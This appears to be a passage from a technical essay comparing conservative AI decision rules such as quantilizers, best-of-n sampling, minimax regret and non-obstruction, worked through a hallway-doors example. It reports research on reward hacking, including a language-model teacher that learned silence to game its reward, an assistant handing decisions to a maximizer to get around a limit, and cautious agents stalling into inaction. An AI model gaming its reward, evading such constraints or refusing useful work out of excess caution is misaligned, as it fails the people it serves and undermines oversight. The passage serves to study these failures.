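3. Choose at random from this top fraction, in proportion to the base chances.

With q = 1, the assistant samples from the unmodified base distribution. As q approaches 0, it takes the highest-scoring action with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

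Suppose D(a) is the base chance of action a, and Q(a) is the chance that the quantilizer takes it. An action entirely inside the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q. An action that is only partly inside has less, and the rest have zero. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If every action has a cost c(a) that is zero or more, it follows that:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If human assistants cause serious accidents in one decision out of 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes them in at most one out of 1,000.

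The proof doesn't use the ranking, so the bound holds whichever goal distribution is right, even if the score is the reverse of what people want. For the same reason, the bound doesn't guarantee any benefit.

### The doors again

Suppose human assistants in the hallway open Door A 5% of the time, Door B 5%, and Door C 10%, and do nothing the other 80%. The table shows what each rule does when the weight on murals, m, is 0.6 or 0.3. The last column gives the true score when the designer assumes m is 0.6 but the right value is 0.3.

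| Rule | Choice at m = 0.6 | Choice at m = 0.3 | Score at m = 0.6 | Score at m = 0.3 | Score if wrongly assuming 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | A | B | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | A 50%, C 50% | B 50%, C 50% | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.375 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | A 25%, B 25%, C 50% | A 25%, B 25%, C 50% | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

The maximizer switches completely from A to B. At q = 0.1, half the probability moves. At q = 0.2, none does, because the three doors exactly fill the top fifth and doing nothing ranks last at both values of m.

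This stability means a lower score than the designer could get by maximizing if they could say how likely each value of m was. They could average the two sets of weights using those probabilities and choose the door that scores highest. Door A or Door B always scores at least 0.5 on the averaged weights, compared with 0.475 for the quantilizer. The quantilizer is a better choice only if the designer can't trust those probabilities either.

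The result also depends on the base chances. The next table keeps q at 0.2 and changes them.

| Base chances of A, B, C and nothing | Choice at m = 0.6 | Choice at m = 0.3 | Score at m = 0.6 | Score at m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 20%, 60% | A 50%, C 50% | B 50%, C 50% | 0.525 | 0.575 |
| 20%, 20%, 10%, 50% | A | B | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 1%, 1%, 2%, 96% | A 5%, B 5%, C 10%, nothing 80% | The same | 0.255 | 0.255 |
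| 15%, 0%, 5%, 80% | A 75%, C 25% | The same | 0.563 | 0.338 |

In the second row, the quantilizer behaves exactly like a maximizer. In the third, it ignores the change in m but hardly helps anyone.

The last row could come from the records of human assistants who worked mainly with painters and never opened Door B. The quantilizer then never opens it either, whatever weight the designer gives to treatment. The base distribution reflects what those earlier visitors wanted, and the designer may not notice.

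Giving every action the same base chance doesn't avoid the problem. With four actions at 25% each, the top fifth is again all Door A or all Door B. The chances also depend on how finely the programmer divides the assistant's actions. Turner and Tadepalli list quantilizers with a uniform base distribution as one example of a retargetable procedure.

### When the bound is empty

Suppose the cost is 1 if the person fails to reach their goal and 0 otherwise. The expected cost can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ordinary actions have an expected cost below q. With the original base chances, people helped by the human assistants fail to reach their goal 74.5% of the time. For q = 0.2, the bound is 0.745/0.2, or about 3.7, which rules nothing out because it is above 1.

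The quantilizer can do worse than the human assistants. With base chances of 20%, 20%, 10% and 50%, someone who needs treatment has a 34.5% chance of getting it from the human assistants. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 and m = 0.6 always opens Door A, so that person never gets it. The bound is useful against harms that ordinary behaviour rarely causes, but ordinary behaviour often fails to get people what they want.

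Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest score of any strategy with the same limit on worst-case cost. Suppose the designer knows only that the base distribution has a low expected cost, not which actions are costly. A strategy that always opens Door A does so 20 times as often as the human assistants. If all the cost comes from Door A, the strategy's expected cost is 20 times as high as theirs. To keep the worst case to 1/q times the base cost, a strategy can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. The highest-scoring strategy under that limit takes the top-ranked actions as often as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does. The designer's goal distribution still determines which actions rank at the top.

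### Errors in both directions

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the theory to cases where the score can underrate actions as well as overrate them. Carey divides true performance into the score and an implicit reward that the designer left out. If the implicit reward averages at least −k over the base distribution and is never more than c for any action, then:

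true performance ≥ average score − k/q − (1/q − 1) × c

The last term is there because an action's terrible hidden effect might not show up in the average if another common action has a hidden benefit. If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. If the reward has a lower limit but no upper one, maximizing the score also has a guarantee, and the best guarantee comes from either copying or maximizing, not from quantilizing.

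A wrong goal distribution produces this mixture of errors. If the designer assumes m = 0.6 and the right value is 0.3, the score is 0.3 too high for Door A and 0.3 too low for Door B. The human assistants open both doors equally often, so the errors cancel and k is 0. But c is 0.3, so at q = 0.1 the formula guarantees a performance of only about −2.2, although the true score can't be negative.

The designer can get a better guarantee by bounding the overrating separately. Ordinary actions are overrated by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 on average, so the quantilizer's actions are overrated by at most ten times that, or 0.15, on average. The quantilizer is therefore guaranteed a score of at least 0.525 − 0.15 = 0.375, which is the score it achieves. But to calculate this guarantee, the designer has to know how wrong the weights might be.

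Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, an agent had to drive a car to a finish line but scored points for being far to the right, so the maximizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot scored points for leaning forward, and the maximizing agent fell over. In the third, a pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best recordings of human play.

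The quantilizing agents performed better than the maximizing agent in all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation only in the robot task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse than imitation in the car and pinball tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so the guarantee was a poor predictor of where quantilizing would help.

### Soft maximization without a base distribution

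Heitzig and Potham's (2026) assistant also samples its actions instead of always taking the best one. It follows a Boltzmann policy, the same rule that describes a Boltzmann-rational person. The probability that it picks an action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power, in bits, that the assistant expects from that action. A delay that lowers every Q by the same number of bits doesn't change these probabilities.

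One reason they give for keeping β finite is that some actions may only seem empowering, because the model is wrong or the measure misses an important aspect of power. A goal missing from the list is one example of such an omission. Full maximization could drive the missed aspect to an undesirable extreme. The 2025 version by Heitzig and Potham likewise lists a finite β as a way to "avoid risks from over-optimization".

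How much this helps in the hallway depends on β. The following figures are for one person and ignore later states. They weight the goals by m, as in Heitzig and Potham's suggested compromise, with ζ = 2 and both inequality parameters set to 1. With β = 1, the assistant opens Door A 48% of the time at m = 0.6 and 24% at m = 0.3, a drop of 24 percentage points. With β = 5, it opens Door A 88% of the time at m = 0.6 and Door B 98% of the time at m = 0.3.

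A low β therefore makes the weights matter less, as a high q does for a quantilizer. But the Boltzmann policy doesn't depend on how often people ordinarily take an action. If an error in the model makes a harmful action look ten bits better than any other, the assistant takes it 1,024 times as often as the next best action, even at β = 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would take it at most ten times as often as it occurs in the base distribution.

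Without a base distribution, the assistant's choice also depends on how the model divides the assistant's own actions. If ten ways of opening Door A count as separate actions, the chance of opening that door at m = 0.3 and β = 1 rises from 24% to 76%.

Developers of language models commonly combine soft maximization with a base distribution. They train a model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The best policy under this penalty gives each action a chance proportional to:

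D(a) × e^(score/τ)

Here τ is the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets this as updating a prior, the original model, on evidence from the reward. With the original base chances in the hallway and τ = 0.1, the chance of opening Door A falls from 53% to 1% when m changes from 0.6 to 0.3.

### Building one

MIRI's suggestion of a human-like base distribution requires records of what people do, or a model that predicts it. Small values of q require many records. For example, the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings in Carey's study is about four games. In a reply to readers published by Forethought, an author of a proposal for risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem. *MONA* (2025), which proposes another way to stop AI systems from exploiting flaws in their rewards, lists the difficulty of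 assessing what counts as "good enough" as a shortcoming.

For language models, a simple approximation is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the original model and keeps the highest-scoring one. It takes each action at most n times as often as the original model does, so the cost bound holds with n in place of 1/q. In the hallway at m = 0.6, best-of-10 opens Door A 40% of the time and best-of-100 opens it 99% of the time, so the choice of m matters more as n grows.

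*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n can perform optimally with the right n if the original model gives good answers often enough, but that a large n leads to *reward hacking*, in which the model exploits errors in the score. It also offers a more cautious sampling method whose performance provably doesn't get worse as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the turning point for reward hacking as the amount of optimization beyond which the true reward falls while the score keeps rising.

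### Many decisions in a row

According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose opening Door A on three visits in a row forces the clinic to close for good. The human assistants would do this by chance in about one of every 8,000 runs of three visits. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and m = 0.6 opens Door A half the time, so it would do this in one of every eight runs. The harm is 1,000 times as likely because the quantilizer is ten times as likely as the human assistants to open Door A on each visit.

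The designer can restore the original bound by ranking whole plans instead of single actions. The expected harm over the whole plan is then at most ten times that of the base distribution. But over ten decisions, the assistant can raise the chance of its preferred action by an average factor of only about 1.26 per decision. A plan covering years of help would hardly differ from ordinary behaviour.

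The same problem arises with plans to get around the rule, since an assistant could hand its decisions to a maximizer, which might score very well. If human assistants do this in one of every million plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses among whole plans does it at most once in 100,000. If the quantilizer instead chooses again at every step, small moves towards handing over its decisions can add up.

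### Staying close and still failing

Two papers from 2024 show that a policy can stay near a base policy and still go wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when a score equals true utility plus a *heavy-tailed* error, one whose extreme values are rare but not extremely rare.

Suppose errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A policy can copy the base model 99% of the time and give one of these answers the other 1%. This raises its average score by about 10 or more, at a divergence of about 0.15 nats. If errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ answers, giving them once in 100,000 answers also adds at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With errors like these, a policy's average score can rise without limit while the policy stays arbitrarily close to the base model, and people may be no better off.

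A quantilizer can't do this, because it limits the increase in each action's probability separately. In the first case, the policy makes the bad answers ten million times as common, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make them at most ten times as common. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among actions that score above a threshold, where raising the threshold corresponds to lowering q. If the error is independent of true utility and has a much heavier tail, the expected true utility falls back to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises, because the agent is then mostly selecting for error.

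If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, strong optimization can work well. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language models and found scores consistent with light tails. In one case, they found a high-scoring text so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.026. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of utility.

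A bounded score prevents this kind of failure, though wrong weights can still lead the assistant to the wrong door. POWER with rewards between 0 and 1 is bounded, and so is individual power, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of goals.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a different weakness, which also affects quantilizers. The base policy is usually a learned imitation of people. In a new situation, a cautious learner has to give some probability to actions that people would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to exclude them. If human assistants never lock the hallway but the imitation gives this a chance of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could lock it once in 100 decisions. The quantilizer's bound on harm is a multiple of the harm the imitation would cause, which can be much greater than the harm caused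 by the people it imitates.

Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weights every computable model of human behaviour by its simplicity. For each model, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts actions that pursue the reward by any means. The extra instructions take a fixed number of bits, and past behaviour can't lower the altered model's weight relative to the original's, because both fit it equally well. If the instructions take 20 bits, the altered model has about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by 20 bits can wait for the event and then follow the altered model. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. A quantilizer over whole plans could follow such a plan every time only if q were as small as about one in a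 million.

Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral, a language model, to play a teacher and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. A strict limit kept the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, yet Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as frequent, because most of the divergence occurred at the start and staying silent after that added little.

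Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which considers several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the assistant asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among those considered, no action gets a higher probability than the trusted people would give it. In that case, a quantilizer that used these probabilities as its base chances and never scaled them up by more than a factor of 1/q would again have an expected harm of at most 1/q times theirs, not counting the requests for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model. The imitator also prevents only what the trusted people would never do, and many of them might open Door A for someone who needs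 a doctor.

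## Planning for the worst case over goals

Someone who needs a doctor gains nothing from Door A, however well it scores on average. Pessimistic optimization gives this failure more weight than averaging does, because it scores each action by its worst case over a set of goals or goal distributions. A pessimistic assistant's caution comes from how it combines scores across goals, so unlike a quantilizer, it can take the same action every time.

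### Four rules at the three doors

Four rules of this kind lead to different choices:

1. The *worst-goal rule* picks the action whose lowest chance across all the listed goals is highest.
2. The *worst-distribution rule* picks the action whose lowest average score is highest, over a set of goal distributions that the designer considers possible.
3. *Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest shortfall from the best available action is smallest.
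4. *Non-obstruction*, Turner's term, allows only actions that leave the person at least as able to reach every listed goal as they would be with the assistant switched off.

If p(a, g) is the chance that the person reaches goal g after action a, the regret of a for that goal is:

regret(a, g) = max over b of p(b, g) − p(a, g)

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) traces minimax regret to Leonard Savage, who suggested the rule without endorsing it. The paper describes the rule as a game in which one player chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the reward function that maximizes that policy's regret.

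The table applies these rules to the original five goals, and treats doing nothing as the state with the assistant off.

| Assistant's action | Lowest chance for any goal | Largest regret | Goals less attainable than with the assistant off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Door A | 0 | 1 | Treatment, home |
| Open Door B | 0 | 1 | All three murals |
| Open Door C | 0.45 | 0.55 | None |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | None |

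The worst-goal rule and minimax regret both select Door C, and neither depends on m, the total weight on murals. Non-obstruction excludes Doors A and B but allows both Door C and doing nothing, so the assistant needs a second rule, such as picking the option with the highest average, to choose between them.

Non-obstruction also depends on what would happen without the assistant. If a fire were about to block every exit, doing nothing would leave every goal at zero, so Door A would pass the test. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction alongside *shutdown instructability*, a variant of corrigibility. They prove that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behaviour and protects the user's autonomy and safety.

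The worst-distribution rule requires the designer to give a range for m. Door A's lowest score is the smallest m in the range, Door B's is 1 minus the largest m, and Door C's is always 0.45. The assistant therefore opens Door C whenever the range extends below 0.45 and above 0.55. If the range runs from 0.5 to 0.6, the lowest scores are 0.5 for Door A, 0.4 for Door B and 0.45 for Door C, so the assistant opens Door A.

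The designer no longer has to pick one value of m, but a small change to an end of the range can still switch the choice. With an upper end of 0.6, moving the lower end from 0.44 to 0.46 switches it from Door C to Door A.

Minimax regret can lead to a different choice from the worst-distribution rule over the same range. If m lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the worst-distribution rule selects Door C, whose lowest score is 0.45, compared with 0.4 for Door B. But when m is 0.3, Door C scores 0.25 less than Door B, while Door B is never more than 0.2 behind the best door. Minimax regret therefore selects Door B.

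Tossing a coin between Doors A and B does better than Door C on the five goals, because it gives the person a 0.5 chance of each of them. The largest regret is also 0.5. But the coin may land on a door that is useless to the person. Door C is the best choice only if the assistant must commit to one door, or if the designer judges the worst case after the toss.

### Which goals are on the list

Except for the worst-distribution rule, these rules don't use the goals' weights. A goal that almost nobody has counts as much as the most common one, and a goal left out of the set still has no effect. Planning for the worst case therefore makes the weights less important and the choice of which goals to include more important.

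Listing ten mural colours instead of three changes neither the lowest chance nor the largest regret, so a designer can no longer favour Door A by adding colours. But splitting a goal can still matter a great deal when an option covers only part of it. Suppose a fourth door guarantees a red mural, treatment or going home, whichever the person wants, but offers no other colour. The lowest chance behind this door is 1 if "a mural" is one goal, but 0 if each colour is a separate goal, in which case Door C is better.

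One added goal can also leave a rule with no answer.

| Goal added to the five | Worst-goal rule | Minimax regret | Actions that non-obstruction allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Door C | Door C | Door C, doing nothing |
| A walk on the moon, which no action makes possible | All tie at 0 | Door C | Door C, doing nothing |
| Seeing the building burn, which requires the assistant to set fire to it | All tie at 0 | All tie at 1 | Door C, doing nothing |

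Nobody can walk on the moon whatever the assistant does, so every action's worst-case chance of success is zero. Minimax regret still works, because the best available chance for this goal is also zero and no action falls short of it. But minimax regret fails when the third goal is included. Any action except arson has a regret of 1 for someone who wants to see the fire, and arson has a regret of 1 for everyone else, so burning down the building ranks as highly as opening Door C.

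A designer could break these ties by comparing the second-worst goals, then the third-worst, and so on. In both cases, this selects Door C again. Tie-breaking can't help when a new goal gives a different action a strictly better worst case than the others.

The same difference between worst cases and regret also appeared in a training experiment. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In training the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always ran to the corner did almost as well as one that looked for the cheese. An adversary helped choose the mazes. When it looked for mazes where the mouse scored lowest, in most settings about 80% of those it collected were unsolvable because the cheese was walled off, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes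 with the cheese in the corner. No policy scores anything in an unsolvable maze, so the mouse could learn nothing from those mazes.

An adversary that looks for high regret gains nothing by choosing mazes where even the best policy scores zero. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes where the cheese is away from where the mouse goes. Regret-based methods were more likely to teach the mouse to go to the cheese, though they sometimes failed.

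Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is within ε of the best possible score on any mixture of the mazes. This works because the mouse can see which maze it is in, so one policy can do well in all of them, but an assistant cannot see the person's goal. In the hallway, no single door has zero regret for everyone, and even the best one, Door C, can have a regret of 0.55.

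### Inferring a reward function and planning for the worst

In these mazes, the goal was fixed and the worst case concerned the facts. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply pessimism to the goal itself. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass, and she forgets that the robot might meet lava. The method has four steps:

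1. The robot treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she probably chose one that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind.
2. It estimates how likely each possible true reward function is. That environment contained no lava, so the evidence doesn't settle whether lava is good or bad.
3. It draws a sample of reward functions according to these probabilities.
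4. It chooses the route with the best worst case over the sample.

If φ lists the features of a route, such as how much of each terrain it crosses, and w gives a reward for each feature, the last step is:

chosen route = the route that maximizes [ min over sampled w of w · φ(route) ]

Choosing the route with the best average reward would have made the robot's uncertainty irrelevant, because that route is the best one for the average reward function.

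In simulations, Alice's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot avoided lava more reliably than one that took the written reward literally. The task was much harder for both robots when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The robot can look for one worst-case reward function for the whole route, or for a different one at each step. The second option is more conservative and was much more robust in the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because, for each dangerous terrain, the sample then needs only a reward function that penalizes that terrain, rather than a single one that penalizes them all.

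The method also needs a reference point, because the worst case depends on where each reward function has its zero. Suppose the designer of the hallway assistant sets the reward for treatment at 0 if the person gets it and −1 if they don't, instead of 1 and 0. This doesn't change anyone's preferences, but the lowest scores are now −1 for Door A, 0 for Door B and −0.55 for Door C, so the worst-goal rule opens Door B.

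Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the starting state, the average features in the training environment, and a measure of the total reward available across all routes. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training map. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

Minimax regret depends on the size of the rewards, but not on where each goal's zero is set, because it compares each action with the best available action for the same goal. If treatment has a reward of 3 and every other goal has a reward of 1, the largest regret is 3 for Door A, 1.65 for Door C and 1 for Door B, so the assistant opens Door B. It makes the same choice whenever treatment is worth more than about 1.8 times as much as a mural. The size of a reward therefore still acts as a weight, as it does in POWER.

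Sampling also makes the plan depend on probabilities again. A reward function with a probability of 1% has about a 40% chance of appearing in a sample of 50. If it appears, it can determine the robot's route, and otherwise it has no effect. Lazzati and Metelli's method avoids this luck by considering every reward function that fits the evidence, but implausible ones then count as much as plausible ones.

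*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of risk-averse planning as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sample, and lists worst-case planning as one way to achieve this. Low variation isn't enough on its own. In the hallway, doing nothing gives every goal the same chance, and so does Door C, but the chance is more than twice as high with Door C.

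### What an agent leaves behind for others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, compare several of these rules within one design. Their agent finishes its own task, and other agents then act in the world it leaves behind. It doesn't know what they want, but it has a probability distribution over *value functions*. Each value function V gives the future reward that someone can expect from a state. When the agent finishes in state s′, having started in s₀, it receives a bonus based on one of the following:

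| Rule | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Average value | Σ P(V) × V(s′) |
| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) among all V with nonzero probability |
| No credit for improvements | Σ P(V) × min( V(s′), V(s₀) ) |
| Worst-off individual | The lowest average value for any one individual |

In the example, the agent plays with a doll and leaves it somewhere for the next agent to use. Under the first rule, it leaves the doll close to most of the other agents. Under the second, it minimizes the longest distance any of them might have to walk. Under the third, it puts the doll back where it was, because any other place would be worse for at least one of them.

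In the hallway, the third rule gives Door C and doing nothing the same score of 0.2, while Door A scores 0.2m and Door B scores 0.2(1 − m). This rule is a softer form of non-obstruction. It discourages the assistant from reducing anyone's chances but gives it no reason to improve them, and it counts a loss only in proportion to the weight of the goal affected. If treatment and going home have a combined weight of 0.01, opening Door A lowers the score by only 0.002. A small benefit elsewhere could outweigh that loss, whereas non-obstruction would still forbid opening the door.

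The fourth rule takes the worst case over individuals but averages over what each individual might want. The second rule can cover both goals and facts, because a value function combines what someone wants with how well they can get it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and they leave open how to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions.

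### Pessimism about how the world works

An assistant can be pessimistic about facts and still average over goals. Suppose it knows only that people's chance of success behind Door C is between 0.15 and 0.6, but is certain about the other doors. If it plans for the worst facts and averages over goals with m = 0.6, it opens Door A. If it plans for both the worst facts and the worst goal, it does nothing, because the worst case is then 0.2, compared with 0.15 for Door C.

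The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, is mainly pessimistic about facts. It has a large set of models of the world, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive. At every step, it does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each model on everything that has happened so far.
2. Starting with the most probable model, it collects models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95.
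3. It finds the policy with the best worst-case reward over those models.
4. It draws one model of the world and one model of a trusted mentor, and estimates how well the mentor would do. If this is better than the worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case reward is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely ever to cause an event that has never happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action. The event only has to be simple enough for the agent's models to detect, so the designer doesn't have to describe it or know that it is dangerous.

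The proof uses a second model that makes the same predictions as the true model until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. As with the environment that Leike and Hutter built to control AIXI, experience before the event can't lower this model's probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the second model stays among those the agent considers, so the worst-case reward from causing the event is zero.

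The threshold may have to be extremely high. If the true model starts with a probability of one half and the twin has about a millionth of its weight, the theorem guarantees 99% safety only if β is within about five billionths of 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period of mentor-led actions would raise the true model's probability, but this wouldn't change the twin's weight relative to the true model. Their agent is also idealized, and nobody could run it with such a large set of models.

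Because the models predict reward, they can capture some uncertainty about goals. The agent's experience might fit one model in which reward is whatever number someone types at a keyboard, and another in which it reflects how satisfied the operators are. Under the second model, seizing the keyboard yields little reward, so the pessimistic agent has a reason not to try it. Cohen and Hutter make this argument informally. Pessimism of this kind wouldn't correct the goal weights in POWER. If the designer rewards an assistant with POWER scores, those scores already incorporate the designer's goal distribution, and a model that predicts them accurately will reproduce it.

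Heitzig and Potham build a different kind of caution into their objective. Their parameter ρ makes the assistant averse to uncertainty about how much power people will have, but this isn't pessimism about goals. The assistant first adds up the person's capabilities for all the listed goals, with equal weights, and only then compares possible futures. For one person and one final state, with the other parameters set to 1, the score is:

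L = −log₂ E[ 2^(−ρP) ], where P is the person's power in bits

Suppose one action leaves the person with 2 bits for certain, and another leaves them with 1 bit or 4 bits with equal probability. At ρ = 1, the gamble scores 1.83 and the certain option scores 2, so the assistant chooses the certain option. At ρ = 0.1, the gamble scores 0.24 and the certain option scores 0.20, so it chooses the gamble.

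Door A leaves the person with 1.58 bits for certain, so no value of ρ penalizes it. Door A is the worst outcome for someone who needs treatment, but in this calculation losing treatment only removes one term from a sum.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using power as a constraint on an assistant that otherwise pursues its user's goals. An action would be permissible only if it kept people's expected long-term power at least as high as it would be if their present power never changed. This resembles non-obstruction, but it compares totals, so Door A would be permissible because it raises the total, even though it rules out two goals.

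### When caution leads to doing nothing

Suppose the person might want everyone to leave the hallway exactly as it is. Doing nothing is certain to satisfy this goal, and opening any door violates it. The table shows the effect of adding this goal to the original five.

| Assistant's action | Lowest chance | Largest regret | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Door A | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
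| Open Door B | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Open Door C | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.33 |

The worst-goal rule and minimax regret now both select doing nothing, and non-obstruction rules out every other action. A tie-breaking rule doesn't help, because there is no tie. Most useful actions change something that somebody could want to keep, so a long enough list of goals can stop the assistant from doing anything.

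Some of the methods above can also stall without such an odd goal. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design*, when it uses the starting state as its reference point, tries to stay where it is if the sampled reward functions disagree strongly. It would also avoid a giant pot of gold that Alice hadn't thought to mention, because it can't tell whether she would like it. The agent in *Be Considerate* can put off a penalty by never finishing its task. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if it doesn't discount the future, every step gives it a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish. Heitzig and Potham warn that requiring people's power never to fall might leave no permissible action.

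One reply is to remove unreasonable goals from the list. Turner, for example, excludes the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI system, because every AI system obstructs it. Few people would object to that exclusion, but the designer must also judge whether it is unreasonable to want the hallway left alone, and some people do want others not to interfere.

A designer could instead limit how much weight a goal can have. Even a loose limit is enough here for an assistant using the worst-distribution rule to open Door C. Suppose at most half of the total weight can be on leaving the hallway alone, and the rest can fall on any of the other goals. Door C's lowest average is then 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, compared with 0.2 for doing nothing. The designer needs some information about the weights to set this limit, but far less than they would need to compute an average.

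Dropping the least likely goals is riskier, because a small change in the weights can determine whether the assistant considers someone who needs a doctor. If the assistant chose goals as Cohen and Hutter choose models, it would add goals in order of probability until their total exceeded β. Suppose β is 0.95, the three murals are equally likely, and treatment is as likely as going home. If the murals have a total weight of 0.96, the assistant considers only the murals and opens Door A. If their total weight is 0.94, it also considers either treatment or going home, and opens Door C.

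Cohen and Hutter respond to paralysis by handing the decision to the mentor. They cite an experiment by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, but they prove that their own agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor while asking it for help less and less often. In one example the agent does better than the mentor, who picks heads or tails with equal probability although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time. These results hold only in the limit and include no estimate of how long the agent will take.

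In the hallway, the mentor could be one of the human assistants from the quantilizer example, who do nothing 80% of the time. Handing over to this mentor gives the person a 25.5% chance of reaching any of the original five goals. That is better than the 20% from doing nothing, but well below the 45% from Door C.

The assistant could also ask the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be the key to dealing with badly specified goals, and *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* reports that minimax regret has proved very effective for guiding questions about one-off decisions. With the original five goals, asking which colour the person would like leaves the largest regret at 0.55, because the assistant still doesn't know whether they want a mural at all. If the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, asking "a mural or something else?"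 and opening the matching door gives them a 0.9 chance of reaching any of the five goals and reduces the largest regret to 0.1. But someone who wants the hallway left alone would truthfully answer "something else", and the assistant would open Door B.
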